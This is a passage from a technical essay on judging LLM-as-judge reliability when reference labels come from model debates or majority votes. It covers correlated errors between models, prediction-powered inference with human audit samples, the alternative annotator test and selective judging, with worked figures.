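The inconsistency is a serious concern for anyone who wants to use debates as reference labels. When a debate reaches different verdicts in the two orders, at least one of them is wrong. ChatEval with Qwen3 4B reached different verdicts on 65.1% of hard pairs, so at least 32% of its verdicts on that set were wrong. Larger debaters may do much better, and a team can measure their inconsistency on its own items without any labels.

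In one published transcript, a debate about tektites, glassy stones that form in meteorite impacts, ended in a unanimous wrong verdict. The first debater falsely claimed that no evidence links tektites to the Chicxulub impact in Mexico, and rejected the answer that mentioned the link. The second and third debaters agreed that mentioning the link was a factual error, and the debaters spent the second round restating the claim. A system that escalates only disagreements would have accepted that verdict as a reference label.

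### Labels from a majority of models

*No-Human in the Loop*, by Zhang, Yao and colleagues at Walmart, presents ScalingEval, which treats the verdict of most models as correct. The judge sees 1,745 pairs of a product and a recommended addition, such as a smartphone and a case, and decides whether each recommendation is appropriate. Every model examines each pair for reasons to accept or reject it, and a pair gets a label if at least 60% of the "top 25 models" agree.

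The study counts 36 models, but these are 12 models at three temperature settings. Most models behave almost the same at all three, so the vote has far fewer independent voters than it seems. Zhang and colleagues select the top 25 voters by a "quality score", which they don't define. OpenAI has five models in the study. If all 15 versions of them were in the top 25, they would have exactly 60% of the votes and could decide a label on their own.

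They then score the same models against the labels. A model's *coverage* is the share of pairs on which it gave a definite verdict, and its *confidence* is the share of those verdicts that match the label. Accuracy counts every undecided pair as an error.

| Judge | Coverage | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.1% | 88.0% | 76.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | 68.8% | 94.7% | 67.2% |
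| GPT-4o | 64.6% | 93.5% | 60.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 52.6% | 79.3% | 42.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.6% | 98.8% | 31.1% |

Zhang and colleagues call Gemini 1.5 Pro the best judge overall. But all 12 models rank in the same order by accuracy as by coverage, so the accuracy ranking mostly reflects how often each model gave a definite verdict. Ranking them by confidence isn't fair either, because a model that decides only the obvious cases will usually match the majority.

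Another problem is that each published kappa equals twice the judge's confidence minus one, which is correct only if chance agreement is 50%. If 80% of the pairs were appropriate and a judge accepted 80% of all pairs, chance agreement would be 68%. Gemini's confidence of 88% would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.63, not the published 0.76.

The vote can't detect an error that most of the models share. In one published example, Claude and Gemini accepted a set of medical scrubs paired with a scrub jacket, while open models flagged that the two garments might be for different genders. The majority accepted the pair, and Zhang and colleagues describe this as resolving an isolated disagreement. The minority may have been right, but the study reports no human check of the labels.

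Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), which covers a competition for debating systems, found that judges from the same model family agreed especially closely. A statistical model estimated the judges' accuracy from their agreement, allowing for some of this dependence, and gave an average of 0.687 for the quality criterion. Against the official labels, the judges' average F1 was only 0.244. Accuracy and F1 aren't directly comparable, but the paper also concludes that consensus doesn't necessarily mean the judges are correct.

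*LISAA* (2024), which tests models' awareness of information security, reports a better result. A later revision selects the group of three judges that agree most with each other. These were GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast and Mistral Small, and their correlations with human scores, 0.87 to 0.91, put them among the top five candidates. Agreement can therefore be a good guide to reliability when the task is easy for the judges, as the researchers believe it was here, although they needed human scores to confirm that the method had worked.

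Improving a judge without human examples may also be hard. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that calibrating its judges helped only when the prompt included human-rated examples, and that rescaling the scores was not enough.

### Labels from deliberate damage

Instead of asking models which text is better, a researcher can make one text worse on purpose. Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, use this method to test automatic metrics, such as BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference text. Despite the title, their "meta-judge" doesn't judge anything. It writes the damaged texts:

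1. Take a good reference text, such as a correct answer or a human translation.
2. Have a language model rewrite it at six levels of damage, from a paraphrase with the same meaning (level 0) to severe fabrication (level 5).
3. Score every version with the metric.
4. Calculate the correlation between the scores and the damage levels, with the sign reversed so that a good metric gets a positive value.

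The intended damage level serves as the ground truth. To test whether it is a good substitute for human scores, Eigler and colleagues used datasets that have both. They ranked 28 versions of seven metrics by their correlation with the damage levels, ranked them again by their correlation with the human scores, and compared the two rankings. A *meta-correlation* of 1 means that the two rankings are identical. The table shows the range over three models that wrote the damaged texts, with and without examples in the prompt.

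| Task | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about Czech local knowledge, in Czech | 0.777 | 0.956 |
| Reading comprehension in English | 0.211 | 0.872 |
| Summaries of news articles | 0.043 | 0.833 |
| Translation from English to Czech | 0.276 | 0.491 |
| Translation from Czech to Ukrainian | 0.794 | 0.945 |

The method works well for the Czech questions and poorly for English-to-Czech translation. The high values for Ukrainian are partly an artefact of one metric's software, which discards Cyrillic letters. That metric fails so obviously that the ranking becomes easier to reproduce.

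For summaries, the result depends almost entirely on which model damaged them. Qwen3 30B reached 0.833, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.043 in one of its settings. Without human scores, a user could not tell which of the two to trust.

A high meta-correlation also doesn't mean that the individual scores are right. On the Czech questions in English translation, the version of BLEU that uses sequences of up to four words had a correlation of 0.45 with human scores, but −0.32 with the damage levels from one setting of Llama 3.3 70B. The damage test would therefore badly underrate a moderately useful metric, probably because a harmless paraphrase changes many words, while a serious factual error may change only one.

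The same procedure could test a language model as a judge, by checking whether it prefers the less damaged of two versions. Eigler and colleagues didn't try this. They warn that the results would be circular if the same model created the damaged versions and judged them. A judge could also pass the test by spotting fabricated facts and still be poor at comparing two accurate answers.

More generally, the test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to put in the instructions. For the support agent that should sound patient, a team could have a model make good replies curt or dismissive. A judge that scored those replies lower might still score long apologies as patient, and the test would miss this at every damage level unless the team had thought to include it. The labels are also wrong wherever the model fails to damage a reply as instructed. Eigler and colleagues accept that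 a new task may still need a small set of human labels to verify that the method works.

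## How many human labels a reliability claim needs

When a task has no answer key, only people can show how often the debaters agree on a wrong verdict. How many items people need to label depends on how accurate the debate labels are and whether the candidate judge makes the same mistakes as the debaters.

### What wrong labels do to a comparison

Suppose that there are two possible verdicts, that a candidate judge is right on a share $a$ of the items, and that the reference labels are right on a share $r$. The judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, the expected agreement rate is

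$$ar + (1-a)(1-r)$$

ScaleEval's labels matched the experts' at a rate of $r = 0.76$. Scored against labels this accurate, a judge that is right 80% of the time gets 65.6%, one that is right 75% of the time gets 63.0%, and a perfect judge gets only 76%. The gap between the first two shrinks from 5 points to 2.6. If each judge is tested on its own sample, telling those two apart takes about five times as many items as it would with perfect labels.

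A team that knows $r$ can solve the formula for $a$ and recover the true accuracies. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach and builds the judge's rates of true and false positives into the estimate. But solving the formula for $a$ works only if the errors are independent. If judge and label are both wrong on a share $d$ of the items, the agreement rate is

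$$a + r - 1 + 2d$$

Shared mistakes therefore raise a judge's score. If the 75% judge is wrong on every item where the labels are wrong, $d$ is 0.24 and the judge scores 99%. The better judge, whose errors are independent, still scores 65.6%.

Far less overlap than this is enough to reverse the ranking. The weaker judge ties with the better one when $d$ rises from 0.06, its value under independence, to 0.073. That corresponds to a correlation of only 0.07 between the judge's errors and the labels' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means errors on exactly the same items. If both judges' errors are equally correlated with the labels' errors, the better judge normally stays ahead. The ranking can become unreliable when one judge resembles the debaters more than the other does.

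The ranking can also reverse when the candidates are more accurate than the labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove this for models scored against another model's answers, and the argument applies to judges too. Suppose every candidate is right wherever the labels are right. Any further correct verdict falls on an item with a wrong label and counts as an error. With labels that are 76% accurate, an 80% accurate judge scores 96% and a 90% accurate judge scores 86%. In a more realistic test, Dorner and colleagues ranked ten leading models using answers from Llama 3 70B, which were 79% accurate, and the order changed considerably.

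If $d$ is unknown, the labels guarantee the right order for two judges only when their true accuracies differ by more than $2(1-r)$, which is 48 percentage points at $r = 0.76$.

### How often models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, such pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

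Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for scoring other models, much as a debate supplies the key for scoring judges. The scores were too high for models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, and too low for more accurate ones. The inflated scores come from shared mistakes, because if errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, such a key would raise a model's score only if the model did worse than guessing.

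Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favour models that resemble them. They had nine judges mark free-text answers from other models as right or wrong, without an answer key. They measured similarity by comparing how often two models gave the same answers with how often their accuracies alone would predict. After controlling for accuracy, they found partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and the judges' marks. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

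Newer models share more of their errors, at least in pairwise comparisons. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. These three were right on 91% to 93% of the RewardBench pairs, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Using leading models from different companies did not help much, since their errors had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for different Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

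These differences are large enough to distort a comparison of judges. Suppose leading models produce debate labels that are 90% accurate, and two candidate judges are each right 80% of the time. One is a leading model whose errors have a correlation of 0.42 with the labels' errors, and the other is a small model with a correlation of 0.07. The leading model would agree with the labels 84% of the time and the small model 76%. The correlation between a judge and a debate may differ from the correlation between two judges, so a team should measure it on its own audit sample.

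Shared mistakes also make consensus less informative. With $n$ judges and an average error correlation $\rho$, the *effective number* of judges is

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

A panel of judges counts as the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as the panel's. The three leading models count as 1.4 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses a panel to check product data, 21 combinations of model and prompt count as about 2.6.

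In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another. Each reference label was the majority answer of 100 people. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. A team that accepted only unanimous answers would have sent the other 681 items to people and still kept 29 wrong labels. Some of those 29 items may have no clear answer, because the 100 people were often split on them.

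A majority vote can be less accurate than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

### Correcting debate labels with an audit sample

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many cheap labels with a few human ones. For each item $i$, let $f_i$ be 1 if the candidate judge matches the debate label and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human label. With $N$ items that have only a debate label and $n$ audited items that have both, the estimate of the judge's agreement with people is

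$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{debate only}} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{audit}} (h_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the judge's rate of agreement with the debate labels, and the second uses human labels to correct that rate. Suppose a judge matches 710 of 1,000 debate labels, or 71%. On 100 audited items, it matches 72 debate labels and 68 human labels. The correction is −4 percentage points, so the judge's estimated agreement with human labels is 67%.

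If the audited items are a random sample, the estimate is right on average however bad the debate labels are. Bad labels make it less precise, though. Its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(h-f)}{n}$$

The table compares this with using only the 100 human labels, assuming the judge's true agreement is 67% and the correction is close to zero. The last column shows how many human labels alone would give the same precision.

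| Method | Variance | Margin of error | Worth in human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 0.0022 | 9.2 points | 100 |
| With 1,000 debate labels, $h$ and $f$ differ on 25% of items | 0.0027 | 10.2 points | 81 |
| With 1,000 debate labels, $h$ and $f$ differ on 10% of items | 0.0012 | 6.8 points | 181 |

If the audited items are among the 1,000, the last two values rise to 89 and 197. In the 25% case, the team would have done better to ignore the debates. With two possible verdicts, $h$ and $f$ differ exactly when the debate label differs from the human one, so debate labels as accurate as ScaleEval's would be close to the 25% case.

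A weight $\lambda$ on the debate labels solves this problem. The new estimate is $\lambda$ times the one above plus $1-\lambda$ times the average of the human labels alone, and the most precise choice is

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h,f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

If the debate labels carry no information about the human ones, the best weight $\lambda$ is 0, and the estimate is as precise as one from the human labels alone. In the two cases above, the best weights are 0.40 and 0.70, and the estimates are as precise as ones from 121 and 219 human labels. A team has to estimate the weight from the audit itself, so its result can still be slightly less precise than if it had used only the human labels.

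These gains don't count the human work on escalated items. Suppose the debaters fail to agree on 20% of 1,000 items and people also audit 100 of the others, for a total of 300 human labels. If 10% of the labels are wrong, all of them on items with consensus, the best combination is worth about 270 randomly chosen human labels, so the team would have done better to skip the debates and label 300 random items. At DREAM's escalation rate of 3.5%, the total falls to 135 human labels, which are worth about 225 random ones. On these assumptions, debate saves human work only if the escalation rate is below about 15%.

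### The factor-of-two limit

More debates can't make up for a small audit. As $N$ grows, the value of each audited item approaches

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

human labels, where $\rho$ is now the correlation between $h$ and $f$. Dorner and colleagues prove that with two-valued scores and random sampling, no unbiased method can do better than this. Their main theorem concerns a language model that scores another model. If its scores match the true ones at a rate of at least one half but no higher than the evaluated model's own true score, then $\rho^2$ is at most one half. The cheap scores can therefore at most double the value of the human labels.

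The theorem carries over to judges, although Dorner and colleagues don't discuss this case. It concerns only two scores that can each be 0 or 1, and $h$ and $f$ are such scores. The evaluated model's true score becomes the candidate judge's accuracy $a$. The rate at which the two scores match becomes the accuracy $r$ of the debate labels, if there are two possible verdicts. The condition is therefore

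$$0.5 \le r \le a$$

If the debate labels are no more accurate than the candidate judge, 100 audited items can never be equivalent to more than 200 human labels, even with a million debates. When a tie is also possible, $h$ and $f$ match more often than the human and debate labels do, because the judge can differ from both labels. The condition then applies to how often $h$ and $f$ match, rather than to the accuracy of the debate labels.

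More accurate labels raise the limit. If the labels contain $\varepsilon$ times as many errors as the judge makes, the limit is $2/\varepsilon$. The next table shows the limit for 100 audited items and a judge that is right 80% of the time. It also shows the value that 100 items would approach if the errors were independent.

| Accuracy of the debate labels | Limit | With independent errors |
|---|---|---|
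| 76% | 200 | 124 |
| 80% | 200 | 136 |
| 90% | 400 | 214 |
| 95% | 800 | 373 |

The gain is smaller when the judge and the labels share mistakes. With 90% accurate labels, the value falls from 214 to 180 if the judge is wrong wherever the labels are wrong.

In experiments on exam questions, Dorner and colleagues found a gain of more than a factor of two only when a leading model of the time scored Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, the gain was always below two. Debate labels are therefore most useful for checking a judge that is much weaker than the debaters. They help least when the judge is as good as the debaters, and this may be the judge a team most wants to approve.

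### Can a judge replace an annotator?

The *alternative annotator test* avoids the need for a single correct label. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether a model represents a group of annotators as well as one of its own members does. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 randomly chosen items, and the test proceeds as follows:

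1. Leave out one annotator.
2. On each item, compare the judge's agreement with the remaining annotators to the excluded annotator's agreement with them.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well, and the share on which the excluded annotator does at least as well. A tie counts for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the annotator's share minus an allowance $\varepsilon$, which reflects the higher cost of human labels.
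5. Repeat this for each annotator and correct for the number of tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose two annotators prefer response A, a third prefers B, and the judge prefers A. If we leave out the third annotator, the judge agrees with both remaining annotators and the third agrees with neither, so the judge wins the item. If we leave out one of the first two, the judge and the excluded annotator each agree with one of the remaining two, so they tie.

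The test guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of the wins in step 5 are false. It doesn't measure the judge's accuracy. It also compares the judge with the annotators, so careless annotators are easier to match than careful ones. Debaters can't replace the human annotators, because the test would then only show that the judge can replace a debater.

Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some prompt. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to projects in which different people label different items. This version repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each, replaces one with the judge's verdict, and compares agreement within this mixed panel to agreement within the all-human panel. By default, the judge may increase disagreement by at most 10%. If the human panel has an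 agreement of 0.60 on a scale like kappa's, its disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel needs an agreement of at least 0.56. The judge passes if resampling shows with 95% confidence that the increase stays within this limit. The guarantee is approximate and improves with more items.

About 100 items are often enough to support a reliability claim. With at least three human labels per item, that requires at least 300 labels. Collecting 300 labels would take 52 hours at the speed measured for SAGE's hard comparisons.

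With the default prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). When Omar and colleagues used the best of five prompts for each judge, 95 combinations passed (47%). Choosing a prompt on the same items used for the test makes false passes more likely, so a team that compares prompts should test the best one on new items. The test can also pass a judge that agrees with the majority but not with a smaller group of annotators. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

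### Judging only the confident cases

A judge that fails on some items may still be reliable on the rest. *Selective judging* accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence is high enough, and otherwise passes the item on. Jung, Brahman and Choi developed this idea in *Trust or Escalate*. Kohli describes it as a framework with provable guarantees that uses a single model's confidence to decide when a person should review an item.

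A guarantee of this kind limits the error rate among accepted verdicts. For a confidence threshold $t$ and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, it has the form

$$P(\text{verdict} = \text{human label} \mid \text{confidence} \ge t) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha$$

and the method must choose a threshold that satisfies this with high probability, such as 95%. One standard way is to label a random sample by hand and test a fixed list of thresholds, from the strictest to the most lenient. At each threshold, the team counts the errors among the accepted items and calculates the highest error rate that is still compatible with the count. It moves on to the next threshold as long as this upper limit stays below $\alpha$, and keeps the last one that passed.

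The same calculation works for consensus if debater agreement is the condition for accepting a label. The table shows how many accepted labels people must check to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a given limit.

| Limit on the error rate | If people find no errors | If people find two errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 628 |

Samples of 50 to 100 items, which are common in current papers, can therefore support an error limit of 5% or 10% but not 1%. Kohli's nine models would miss even the 10% limit, because their 29 errors in 319 unanimous answers are compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%.

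If too many errors get through, a team can also set a threshold on the debaters' stated confidence, as Wang and colleagues did, or accept only agreement in the first round.

The guarantee also applies only to the average over all accepted items, so the errors may fall mostly on one system's responses. It holds only for new items like those in the sample. Dorner and colleagues point out that skipping uncertain items can bias an evaluation if the skipped items are related to how well the evaluated model does. For example, if a judge is unsure mainly when system X wins narrowly, dropping those items removes some of X's wins.

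### Why escalated items are not enough

It's tempting to use the human verdicts on escalated items as the audit, but they contain no information about false consensus.

Suppose that debaters agree on labels for 800 of 1,000 items, and people decide the other 200. Of the 800 agreed labels, 8 might be wrong, or 160 might be. If the human verdicts are right, 99.2% of all labels are correct in the first case and 84% in the second. The disagreements and the human verdicts could be the same in both cases, so we can't work out from those 200 items which case we are in.

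The error rate on the escalated items is a poor estimate of the error rate on all items. People might find that the majority of debaters was wrong on half of the escalated items, but these were selected because the debaters disagreed, so they are probably harder than the rest. They also leave out every item that all the debaters get wrong in the same way.

The audit therefore has to include items with consensus, drawn at random. The escalated items don't need a second label, so a team can spend its whole audit on the others. With an escalation rate $e$ and an error rate $c$ among the audited consensus labels, the accuracy of the full set of labels is

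$$e\,q + (1-e)(1-c)$$

where $q$ is the accuracy of the human verdicts on escalated items. If a candidate judge will be scored separately by class or by system, the audit needs enough items from each group, because a low overall error rate can hide a high one in a single group.

### What to report

Readers can interpret an agreement rate with debate labels only if they also know the escalation rate, how many consensus labels human annotators audited, and how many of those labels the annotators rejected. The report should also describe how the team chose the audited items and whether the annotators had seen the debates.

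Readers also need to know where each label came from. In the test set of *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people scored only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper reports these numbers and explains that its agreement figures mostly measure agreement with that model.

The report should name every debater and candidate judge, and identify any that are the same model, come from the same family or share a developer. If any overlap, it should give each judge's agreement on the audit sample with both the debate labels and the human labels.

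Finally, every estimate needs a confidence interval based on the number of items, not the number of individual votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges compared preferred responses with rejected ones on samples of 100 pairs. The difference was significant in 79% of samples when the analysis treated each sample's 1,000 votes as independent, but in only 52% when it counted each pair once. The same applies when several debaters or annotators label one item. To compare two judges, a team should calculate the difference between them on each item and base the interval on those differences.

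A report on an imaginary judge might read as follows. Three models debated 1,000 items. They disagreed on 120 (12%), and one person decided those. Annotators who had not seen the debates checked a random 100 of the items on which the models agreed and rejected 6 of the labels, so the estimated rate of false consensus among such items is 6% (95% interval 2% to 13%). No debater shares a developer with the candidate judge. Corrected using the 100 checked items, the judge's estimated agreement with people is 78% (interval 73% to 83%).
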